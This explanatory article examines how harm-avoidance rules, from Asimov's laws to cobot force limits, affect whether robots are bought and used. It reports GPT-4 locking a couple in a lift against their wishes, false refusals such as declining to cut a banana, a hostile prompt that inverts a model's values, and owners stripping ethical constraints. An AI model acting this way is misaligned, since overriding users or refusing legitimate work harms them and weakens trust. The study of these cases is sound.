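# How ethical constraints on autonomous robots affect their adoption in military and commercial use

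## What harm-avoidance constraints are and why buyers might reject them

A harm-avoidance constraint is a rule that stops an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that chooses its own actions, from acting in ways that would hurt people, whatever its owner orders. Novelists and engineers have proposed such rules since the 1940s. One recurring objection is that the firms and armies that pay for robots would refuse machines that put a stranger's safety above the owner's instructions. This objection is mainly about adoption (the purchase and regular use of a system, as distinct from its invention or trial), not about whether the rules would work.

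### Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known constraint comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked out his Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell, and first published them in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law contains two duties. A robot "may not injure a human being", and it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless an order conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

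A robot can meet the duty not to injure people by standing still, but this does not satisfy the other duty, usually called the inaction clause, which requires it to step in wherever it detects danger. The clause sets no limit on how far the robot may go, and can leave it stuck when it can save only one of two people.

Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) treats Asimov's stories as a thought experiment in engineering. It retells one in which officials reject the inaction clause, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm by failing to act. Robots with the clause keep "rescuing" staff whose work requires brief and fairly harmless exposure to gamma radiation, so the officials obtain robots without it. The new robots work, but their safeguards have a gap. A robot could drop a heavy weight towards someone if it was able to catch it in time, but once the weight was falling,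 no rule would require the robot to catch it.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the Three Laws and had it run a lift in a text dialogue. After one passenger mentioned a lockdown against a deadly virus, a couple who seemed not to know about it got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety. It released them only after a later prompt told it that some time had passed, reasoning that longer confinement might do more harm than good. This was a single dialogue, and another run might have ended differently. GPT-4 confined the couple because of the First Law's inaction clause, since the lift would not have injured anyone by taking them to the lobby. It is hard to imagine a building manager buying a lift that behaves this way.

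Clarke also notes that the laws treat no class of humans, not even owners, as more deserving of protection or obedience, whereas people ordinarily assume that an information system exists mainly for its owner's benefit. Buyers might therefore object to paying for a Three Laws robot that gives them no priority over a passer-by.

### Strict and conditional constraints

As worded, the First Law is a strict constraint, meaning it has no exceptions. A conditional constraint permits harm when stated conditions hold. For example, under the laws of war, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter but may not target a bystander.

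Two British sets of rules for people who make robots differ on whether robots may ever be designed to harm humans. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics* rules out any work whose purpose is to harm humans "for any reason". *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) contains a milder rule, which academics and people from industry drafted in 2010 at a meeting of two British research councils. Under that rule, nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans "except in the interests of national security".

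Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, explains the origin of the exception in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*. A plain ban would have suited the pacifist wishes of most people in the room, but armies were already using robots as weapons, and the drafters thought that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would reduce their influence. The British government also had its own security and a large arms industry to consider. The drafters therefore relaxed a strict constraint to meet a military customer's needs before anyone had tried to sell a robot under it. Bryson still thinks the remaining rule is worth having because it keeps armed robots out of civil life. Digital Trends quotes the same rule without the exception from BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics, but the standard is guidance for designers and does not bind any ministry of defence.

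Strict constraints tend to soften even in fiction. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie knocks the breath out of a child while snatching her from the path of a tractor, a small injury that saves her life. In 1985 Asimov made the First Law conditional by adding a "Zeroth Law", which protects humanity and overrides the other three. Engineers who write rules for real machines often start with conditional constraints. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which uses a robot taxi as its example, sets the goal of avoiding "unjustified harm", since even a careful drive to the shops exposes people to some risk. Somebody then has to decide which harms are justified.

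### Where a constraint can sit

Who can remove a constraint depends largely on where it is built in. Asimov built his laws into the circuitry of a robot's brain, so the machine is physically unable to break them. In his novel *The Caves of Steel*, a roboticist estimates that developing the theory for a brain without the laws would take fifty years, so an owner who dislikes them has no other robot to buy.

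A constraint can instead be a software check on actions. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that examines a task before a robot controlled by a language model carries it out. An owner with access to the code could presumably remove the gate.

Training a model to follow rules disperses them through the numbers that make up the model, rather than keeping them in a separate part. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that He and colleagues describe, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two further answers fits a principle better, and developers use those judgments in another round of training.

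A contract can limit how a robot is used without changing the robot itself, but a customer can break it and take the consequences. The manufacturer in Asimov's stories leases its robots instead of selling them, so it can recall old models after 25 years at most. Software firms similarly set usage policies, which state in the contract what customers may not do with the product.

Finally, the constraint can be set in law. Clarke points out that Asimov's scheme implicitly depends on this, because the state would have to make it illegal to build a robot that was not subject to the Three Laws. It matters a good deal to a buyer that a law also binds the buyer's competitors.

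### The case against adoption

Asimov's customers get the laws with every robot, whether they want them or not. Real customers can usually go elsewhere, and the argument that they would do so comes largely from two short opinion pieces. The science-fiction novelist Robert J. Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, made the general case. Peter W. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, then at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, made the military part of it sharper. As a set of premises it looks like this:

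1. Businesses and armed forces pay for robots, and whoever pays decides what goes into them.
2. Businesses do not take on fundamental safeguards of their own accord, and no industry has accepted an absolute ban on causing harm.
3. Armed forces want robots that can harm the enemy.
4. A strict constraint would burden a business and defeat the purpose of an armed force.
5. Machines become intelligent by small steps, so there is no moment at which anyone could impose a constraint on all of them.
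6. Therefore businesses and armed forces will not adopt robots under strict constraints.

For premise 2, Sawyer cites the tobacco, car and nuclear industries. For premise 5, he cites ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychiatrist and had nothing in its logic to keep it from reopening a user's old mental wounds. One could object that ELIZA is too primitive to need safeguards, but Sawyer asks who would then decide which later program does need them.

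Singer's evidence for premise 3 is that nobody arms a Reaper drone with Hellfire missiles to keep people from harm. He finds that military funders also want the reverse of the other two laws. An army has no use for a robot that obeys any human being, because Osama bin Laden could then give it orders, and it often sends a robot because the robot is expendable.

The three industries support premise 2 less than they seem to. By Sawyer's own account, they resisted safeguards that outsiders imposed, and motorists kept buying cars after the safeguards arrived. This history is good evidence that firms rarely adopt safeguards voluntarily, but adoption depends on customers, and it is poor evidence about them.

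Premise 3 is better supported, but it establishes less than Singer's tone suggests. Sawyer's (2007) editorial in *Science*, *Robot Ethics*, opens with an American drone that bombed two people who appeared to be planting explosives near Qayyarah, Iraq. Human operators found the two people and dropped the bomb remotely, and human crews also fly the Reaper. Purchases of such drones prove a demand for remote-controlled weapons, but they don't show what limits an army would accept on a machine that picks its own targets. The conclusion also covers only strict constraints. An army that rejects the First Law might still buy a robot that follows the laws of war. Singer and Sawyer both say that the military pays for much robotics research, but neither gives a figure or names a sale that fell through because of a safeguard.

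Singer also objected that nobody could build the laws into a machine. He quoted Rodney Brooks of the robot maker iRobot to that effect, and the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who complained that the laws are in English and asked how anyone was supposed to program that. This was a fair objection in 2009, but it is much weaker now that language models take rules in English, as the lift dialogue shows. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt with which a model grades answers as ethical, neutral or non-ethical under the Three Laws. It is less clear how well models apply such rules. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) also objects that Asimov assumed a stable chain from one human commander to one machine, while developers now reuse a single model across many settings. But a supplier can offer at least a rough version of the constraint today, so buyers can choose whether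 to accept it.

Constraints might also help sales. Boden and colleagues concede that their ban on robot weapons "limits the commercial capacities of robots", but defend it as essential if people are to accept robots as safe in civil society. Bryson recalls that the research council behind the meeting feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Boden and colleagues also argue that robots are tools, so any rule must bind the people who design, sell and use them, and some person is always responsible for the damage. An owner who is responsible for injuries has a selfish reason to want a machine that avoids them. The claim that constraints help sales is still a prediction, supported by no more sales data than Sawyer's or Singer's.

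### What counts as harm

The premises all depend on the meaning of "harm", which is not settled. Sawyer uses the word very broadly. He writes that taking away someone's job "absolutely is harm in the Asimovian sense", so a Three Laws robot could never replace a worker. Under that definition, the First Law forbids most commercial automation, so businesses would reject it.

Safety engineers generally define harm more narrowly. The entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, covers injury to people's bodies or health and damage to property or the environment, but not the loss of a job. BS 8611, however, comes close to Sawyer's reading. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, report that the standard defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being or the good of society and the environment, and that it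 lists loss of employment among the hazards. The current edition, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), also includes psychological and social hazards alongside physical ones.

The difference is in what a designer must do after finding a harm. Under the standard, the designer assesses the risk and reduces it. Winfield and Winkle work through the example of an imaginary robot teddy bear and conclude that parents might rely on its child-minding function so heavily that the designers should remove that function but keep the bear. Robots can therefore be sold under a broad definition of harm as long as the constraint is conditional. A strict constraint is often tolerable too if harm means injury. Sawyer's argument is persuasive largely because it combines the broadest definition with the strictest rule, but hardly anyone has proposed selling a robot with both. For language models, the ambiguity is also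 a practical problem, because He and colleagues warn that a model told to minimise harm may switch unpredictably between a narrow and a broad reading, which would leave the buyer unsure which constraint applied.

### Four relations between harm and use

How harm relates to the work a buyer wants done also varies. In a factory or on the road, harm is an accident that nobody wants, and the owner or the maker may have to pay for it. According to Sawyer's editorial, a Michigan jury awarded $10 million to the family of the first person killed by a robot, who died in 1979. Premise 4 then depends on weighing the speed or output lost to the constraint against the injuries it prevents.

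In brokerage, harm is a loss to the counterparty, the person or firm on the other side of a trade or negotiation. A better price for the client is a worse one for the counterparty. Whether a software agent can do the job therefore depends almost entirely on how harm is defined. The engineers' definition lets it bargain as hard as it can, but under Sawyer's it could barely do the job.

A security robot occasionally needs to harm someone to do its job. It may patrol for years without touching anyone and then need to hold an intruder. Clarke observes that the First Law alone gives the robot no way to tell a good person from a bad one, and it might have to stop a victim from fighting back to protect the attacker. How much usefulness a buyer loses depends on how often force is necessary and whether a human guard could use it instead.

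When a weapon is meant to cause harm, Premise 4 is true almost by definition for strict constraints. It is still unclear whether armed forces will accept conditional constraints.

The premises therefore need a separate test in each of these settings. A purchase in one setting, such as a factory's choice of a slower, safer robot arm or an air force's order for missiles, is weak evidence about what buyers in another will accept.

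## Robots programmed to prevent all harm

A robot under a strict constraint may perform poorly long before its owner objects to the rule itself. To prevent all harm, it has to predict what the people around it will do, work out how each of its own moves would change that, and act in time. Engineers have built small robots that do this successfully in simple situations, but dither or stop in slightly harder ones.

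### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that follows something close to Asimov's First Law, inaction clause included. Its "consequence engine" is a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and tries out moves before the robot makes them. They explain it with a robot and a person near a hole in the ground, with the person walking towards the hole. The engine works in four steps:

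1. It lists the actions open to the robot.
2. It simulates each action together with the person's likely movement.
3. It scores the danger of each outcome, for the robot and for the human, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It selects an action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot does what is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, even at its own expense.

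| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot avoids the hole, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

The engine selects "ahead right" because that action has the lowest danger score for the human, 4. The robot bumps into a person to keep her out of a hole. Read literally, the First Law forbids the bump if it hurts her, but it also forbids letting her fall. Winfield and colleagues accept that their scheme sometimes compromises the ban on injury to rescue someone.

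The physical trials used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One was the rescuer and the others stood in for humans. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, that only the rescuer could detect. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second the engine could test about 30 moves, simulating each one ten seconds ahead.

In every run with one "human" heading for the hole, the rescuer left its route, turned the other robot away and carried on to its own destination. Winfield and colleagues then sent two "humans" towards the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58%, including both in 9%, and neither in the other 14 runs. In one of those failures, the engine favoured neither rescue, so the robot went for both at once and reached neither. It also took 21.2 seconds to get to its own destination, compared with 14.8 in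 a run with one "human".

Many of the successes were luck. The robots never started from exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought that deciding what the rule should be was an ethical question, not one for engineers.

These were toy robots in an arena whose layout the engine already had, and the "humans" walked in nearly straight lines. There is little to compare them with; three years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had put moral principles into real robots.

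### Deadlock

Clarke had already found this fault in Asimov's stories. In "Runaround", two laws conflict when a robot has a weakly worded order to approach a source of danger and a strong drive to protect itself. It circles the danger at the distance where the two balance. Clarke points out that a single law can also produce deadlock, as when two humans are in equal danger, which is almost the same situation as in the e-puck trial.

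In Asimov's later novels, a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to it. This rule would probably have helped the e-puck, since it sometimes had time for a second rescue after the first. Ties are therefore fairly easy to fix, provided that someone is willing to let a machine choose at random which of two people to save.

Deciding when to act is a harder problem. A robot that sees someone in danger can act at once or gather more information, which might reveal a better plan or another person in worse trouble. The First Law doesn't specify when to stop looking, so the robot risks what Clarke calls "paralysis by analysis". The e-puck avoided this problem because its designers gave it half a second to consider about 30 options.

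Strangers could also use the laws against the owner who paid for the robot. Clarke observes that an intruder might disable a robot guard by ordering it to wait, and that someone could try to force a robot to hurt another person by threatening suicide if it refused.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also get stuck when nobody is in danger. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, 2010) describes how this happens in crowds. A robot crossing a busy hall has to predict where each person will be over the next few seconds. The predictions get less certain the further ahead they go, so the area the robot must avoid around each person grows. With enough people, these areas cover every route. A planner that accepts no risk of collision then stops, even though pedestrians are crossing the same hall without difficulty.

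Suppose a route passes 50 people, and the planner gives each an independent 2% chance of stepping into the robot's path. The chance that the route stays clear is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Even a planner with a fairly loose safety threshold would reject that route.

Trautman and Krause argue that a robot may find no gap in a dense crowd, however accurately it predicts each person's path, if it assumes that everyone will walk on regardless of it. Pedestrians get through because other pedestrians make way. Their planner therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, and treats combinations in which any two come too close as unlikely. The robot follows its own path in one of the remaining combinations, many of which have people stepping aside. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, the planner did about as well as the pedestrians or better.

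A strict constraint forbids this remedy, because the robot moves towards floor that somebody is still standing on and relies on that person to move. Usually the person does, but someone looking at a phone may not. The engineer therefore has to choose between a robot that crosses the hall and a rule that allows no risk. Makers of self-driving cars face the same choice at higher speeds. Clarke reached much the same conclusion from fiction, where almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody, so a useful robot must judge how far it can bend the laws.

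### How users might loosen the rule

The officials in Asimov's gamma-radiation story dropped only the inaction clause and kept the ban on injury, presumably because the ban never interrupted anyone's work. Clarke concludes from the resulting gap that someone must be able to check which rules a robot actually has. Real owners could do much the same as the officials by buying a robot and removing the part of the constraint that costs them money, an outcome that Sawyer and Singer leave out.

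The consequence engine would be easy to remove. Winfield explains on Robohub that it runs beside the controller and only blocks bad actions, much as the "ethical governor" proposed for military robots would. The 2014 design works normally without it, except that it can no longer look ahead.

An owner could also keep the engine and change its purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, had one small humanoid robot play a person choosing between two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. A second robot, the assistant, knew which was which. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button. About once a second it simulated all five options and scored where each would leave the person and itself. Each score *q* depends on the distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

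*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. One line of code then turned the two scores into a value for the option, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line:

- **Value = the person's score.** The assistant waved the person away from the wrong button and otherwise left her alone.
- **Value = the assistant's own score.** It went to the right button itself, and blocked the person if she was heading there too.
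- **Value = minus the person's score.** It pointed to the wrong button when the person was about to choose correctly, and did nothing when she was already making a mistake.

In the conference version, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) call this result "hardly surprising", because a robot needs the same predictions to help people as to harm them. The result still gives reason to doubt that a constraint will stay in place if the robot's owner dislikes it. Such an owner would probably have little use for the aggressive robot, but might well want the competitive one, which could benefit whoever programmed it.

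Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that robots should have no ethical settings that users can adjust and should confirm their rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version of their paper, a failed check disables the robot. In the 2018 version, the robot keeps running without its ethical rules, so an owner could perhaps escape the constraint by disconnecting the network. They doubt that either arrangement would stop a determined hacker, and they call for legislation in both versions. In the 2018 version, they also question whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make explicit ethical decisions at all.

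### Constitutions for robots run by language models

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "constitution" to mean a set of written rules for a robot's language model. The rules go at the start of the model's prompt, and the model checks each instruction against them. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the rules without programming.

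The Google DeepMind team built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. It is a large set of instructions that a model must judge as undesirable or not. Some questions start from photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot. An image generator adds it to the photograph, and the model then writes safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene. Other questions come from American hospital injury reports or from science fiction. A model's score is the share of its answers that match those of human judges.

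The team tested 339 constitutions on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. It ran each test normally and then with a hostile prompt that told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Rules in the prompt | Agreement with people, normal prompt | Agreement with people, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% |
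| Best machine-written constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. Even so, the Three Laws seem to add little to a model whose judgment is already sound, but they seem to help a good deal when someone has tampered with the model. The best constitution does better still, but it is about 300,000 characters long, which slows the model down, and few owners would read it. A constitution of 12,545 characters came close, averaging 82.3% over the two conditions, compared with 84.3% for the best one.

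A model wrote the amended laws in the third row automatically, by looking for cases where a rule fails and rewriting the rule to cover them. For the First Law, Sermanet and colleagues give the case of a robot surgeon that refuses a life-saving operation because it may not injure a human being. Clarke's practical answer to hard medical cases was to keep robots out of the operating theatre. The amended law instead requires the robot to minimise harm, which makes a strict constraint conditional and may let the robot operate. Yet the amended laws matched human judgment less often than the originals under both prompts, so an exception that allows one useful task can make a rule worse elsewhere. The problem may lie in these particular rewrites, because amendment improved many of the machine-written constitutions.

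Overcaution also appeared in a live demonstration in which the model screened instructions using a video feed. It correctly allowed cutting a banana and correctly rejected cutting a hand. Another time, it rejected cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. This was a false refusal, meaning that the request was legitimate for the user who made it. The benchmark's score counts a false refusal and a missed danger as one error each. A buyer would want separate figures, because a missed danger can injure someone, while refusing to cut a banana is only an inconvenience.

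Some generated rules would be a nuisance in most places, such as one against touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues expect people to edit constitutions for each site. A factory might want its robots to stop moving whenever people are nearby, while a hospital may need them to work close to patients. This flexibility should make constitutions easier to sell, but it also lets owners delete any rule they find inconvenient. The team suggests checking each robot's text against an official copy on a trusted server, but leaves the security work to future research.

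### Later tests of robot models

A model can recognize danger as people do and still break a simple physical limit. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The models did much worse when given an image and a rule about the robot's limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the rule.

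Judging when to intervene was also difficult. In videos of accidents about to happen, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last useful moment to step in was within half a second of the human judges' answer in 56% of cases. More "thinking" before answering reduced errors about physical limits, and the small, fast models that suit a robot's onboard computer generally did worse than large ones. Clarke's problem of when to stop analysing and act therefore remains unsolved, and developers may have to accept slower robots to get safer answers.

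Those models are now a year old. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports a small test of six newer ones on four unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. The paper does not list the other two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the models that usually refused. Cutting up a doll hurts nobody, so whether an owner would welcome the refusal depends on the robot's job, and a toy recycler, for example, would not.

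In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to the newsletter article *gemini robotics er 2 explained*, it tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's other software and asks a human when it should. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, objects that passing such a test does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The site matters for one feature described in the newsletter, the new model's ability to halt a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restart it once the area is clear. This would cause almost no delay in a warehouse that is empty at night, but in a hospital corridor it might keep the robot stopped until visiting hours end.

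## Force and speed limits on factory robots

Nobody in a factory wants a robot to hit a worker, so an owner's main objection to a constraint meant to prevent harm is that it slows the robot and reduces output.

The usual safeguard for an industrial robot is a fence, or a light curtain that stops the arm as soon as someone crosses it. Behind the fence, the arm can move as fast as its motors allow because nobody is within reach. A collaborative robot, or cobot, shares its workspace with people. Cobots are generally light and padded, and those that may touch people while moving have to move slowly enough not to injure them.

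### How hard a robot may hit someone

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, a specification that limits the force and pressure a robot may exert on each part of the body. Most of its requirements are now in the main standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, which BSI's *Robotics* (2025) reproduces for Britain. The contact limits are in an "informative" annex, which makes them guidance, as they were in 2016. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, can be collaborative. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* gives the example of a weak robot that still needs a guard because it is handling a knife.

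The pressure limits are based on a study, commissioned by Germany's statutory accident insurers, in which researchers pressed on 100 people until it began to hurt. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the insurers' umbrella body, the limit for each spot is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the subjects had apparently begun to feel pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and should keep injuries below the lowest grade on a standard medical scale. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that later calculated new limits from tests on over 100 people, objected that nobody had verified the existing limits on human subjects. This criticism fits the force limits better than the pressure limits, which came from tests on people.

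Force and speed limits are conditional constraints. A robot may hit a worker, and even cause slight pain, as long as the impact stays under the limit. A strict constraint against causing pain would rule out most work alongside people, because no designer can guarantee that a robot arm moving among them will never cause any.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A designer needs to know how fast the robot may move, so ISO/TS 15066 converts the force limit into a speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out the reasoning, which comes to three steps:

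1. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. Compressing it until the force reaches the limit *F* takes energy *F*²/2*k*.
2. Assume that all the energy of the collision goes into the body part. That energy is *μv*²/2, where *v* is the speed at which robot and person meet. The reduced mass *μ* combines the robot's mass and the body part's: *μ* = 1 / (1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ).
3. Set the two energies equal and solve for the speed: *v* = *F* / √(*μk*).

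*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the specification's formula for a robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. An arm with 26 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 15 kg.

Suppose this arm hits someone in the chest. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. The reduced mass is 1 / (1/15 + 1/40) = 10.9 kg, and √(10.9 × 25,000) is about 522. The force limit is 140 N if the robot pins the person against something, and twice that if the person can move away. The arm may travel at up to 140/522 = 0.27 m/s where it could pin someone, and up to 280/522 = 0.54 m/s elsewhere.

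The same calculation gives quite different speeds for other parts of the body:

| Body region | Force limit, free impact | Stiffness | Mass | Speed limit for the 15 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower leg | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.67 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |

The head gets no extra allowance for free impacts, and DGUV tells designers to keep it out of the robot's reach altogether.

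The speed limit for the hand is high because the hand is light and gets knocked aside. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) gives much lower speeds for a hand and a 30 kg robot arm, 0.26 m/s for a free impact and 0.13 m/s for a pinned hand. Those figures fit the formula only if the hand cannot move at all. With the 5.6 kg that the paper lists as the mass of a human arm, the formula gives about 0.51 and 0.25 m/s. An engineer's assumption about how much of the person's arm moves with the hand can therefore change the permitted speed for a free impact by a factor of five.

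The formula can also mispredict the force. Rustler and colleagues drove the arm into a fixed measuring device at 0.4 m/s. After correcting for foam padding, they found an average force of about 117 N, while their two versions of the formula predicted 175 and 210 N. The average was below the 140 N limit, but the results varied by ±53 N, so some impacts probably exceeded it. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports that the formula both overestimated and underestimated the force for two cobots, and that impacts were weaker farther from the robot's base. A plant that relies on the formula may therefore run its robot too slowly in one place and dangerously fast in another.

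### What the lower speed costs

The loss of output depends on how much of the job is movement. Suppose the robot travels 2 m for each part and spends 4 seconds gripping and placing it. Ignoring acceleration, an eight-hour shift looks like this:

| Speed | Time per part | Parts per shift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, no contact limit | 6.0 s | 4,800 | – |
| 0.54 m/s, chest, free impact | 7.7 s | 3,730 | 22% |
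| 0.27 m/s, chest, pinned | 11.5 s | 2,510 | 48% |

Most factories could remove a fence without losing half their output, a loss few would accept. Rustler and colleagues point out that in an open workspace, the arm can generally pin someone only when it moves towards the surface it stands on, so the slowest speed applies to a small part of the route. The loss also depends on the job. If the robot spent 20 seconds per part driving screws instead of 4 seconds placing it, even the slowest speed would reduce output by only about 20%.

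Stopping also slows a robot's work. Industrial cobots usually stop at any touch. Rustler and colleagues compared this practice with a controller that stopped only when the estimated force was too high. In their test, an arm had to push past three hanging buckets of stones and press on the measuring device. At 0.6 m/s, the task took 14.5 seconds with the usual practice and 8 seconds with the new controller. At 0.4 m/s, the times were 21 and 6.3 seconds. The gain would be much smaller on a real line, where a robot would rarely bump into anyone.

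Other engineers accept the force limits and try to raise the speed they allow. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi simulated a controller that makes a robot arm behave as if it had half its mass, which cut one movement from 3.86 to 2.84 seconds. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) adjusts the formula for safe speed to account for a soft covering on the robot. The adjusted formula was generally more accurate when the robot had one.

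### Slowing down only when someone is near

The main alternative, speed and separation monitoring, lets the robot run fast until a person approaches. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual three-zone arrangement. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the outer zone, slows when someone enters the middle one and stops when someone enters the inner one.

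The stopping distance has to cover how far the person walks before the robot stops, how far the robot travels while reacting and braking, and any sensor error. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated this distance in *Safe physical HRI* for a cobot moving at 1 m/s that took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 0.85 m in that time. The robot adds 0.10 m while reacting and 0.22 m while braking, for a total of 1.17 m. If the sensor measures only from the robot's base, the arm's reach of 0.8 m must be added, so the robot has to stop for anyone within about 2 m, which in a cramped plant could include the worker at the next bench.

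Stopping the robot whenever someone is near allows more output than always running it slowly only if people don't come close too often. In the example above, a robot that otherwise runs at 1 m/s makes more parts than one that always runs at 0.54 m/s if people are near for less than about 22% of the shift. Frequent stops also make output hard to plan, and *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) names safety stops as a major source of uncertainty in cycle times.

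A factory can combine the two methods. Svarny and colleagues tested five arrangements, with 20 runs each, on a mock pick-and-place task in which a person occasionally reached in to replace an object. The fastest arrangement kept the robot at full speed until some part of a person came within 1.33 m, then slowed it to 0.42 m/s, a speed at which contact was acceptable. The robot stopped only if the person's head came within 0.60 m. But their camera had no safety rating, so a factory could not have relied on it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that industry still usually uses light curtains to stop robots, although methods that track people continuously can keep a robot moving with someone about 20 cm away.

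### Who buys cobots, and why

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts installations of industrial robots in 2025 at more than 600,000, up 11% on the year before. That total combines fenced robots and cobots, so it does not show how many buyers accept the contact limits. A count of cobots alone would not show this either, because a factory can put a cobot behind a fence and run it at full speed.

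The federation attributes demand partly to labour shortages, better sensors and easier programming, which lowers installation costs and attracts new customers, according to *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, a compilation of public figures, credits cobots with leading smaller plants to adopt robots. This is plausible, but a small plant might choose a cobot because it has no room for a fence or because it has no robot programmer, and only the first reason relates to safety limits.

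Payload is harder to separate from safety. DGUV considers heavy workpieces unsuitable for fenceless work because their inertia usually pushes a collision over the limits, so when a buyer rejects a cobot for lifting too little, the limits are part of the reason. Ease of programming is separate from the limits, since a manufacturer could offer the same software on a fenced robot. The buyer of a cobot saves the cost of a fence but has to pay for force measurements and, in Germany, regular inspections. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports that the 2025 revision relaxes the control requirements for very weak robots, which may reduce the cost of the smallest machines. Isolating the effect of the limits would require comparing buyers offered the same arm at the same price, with and without the limits.

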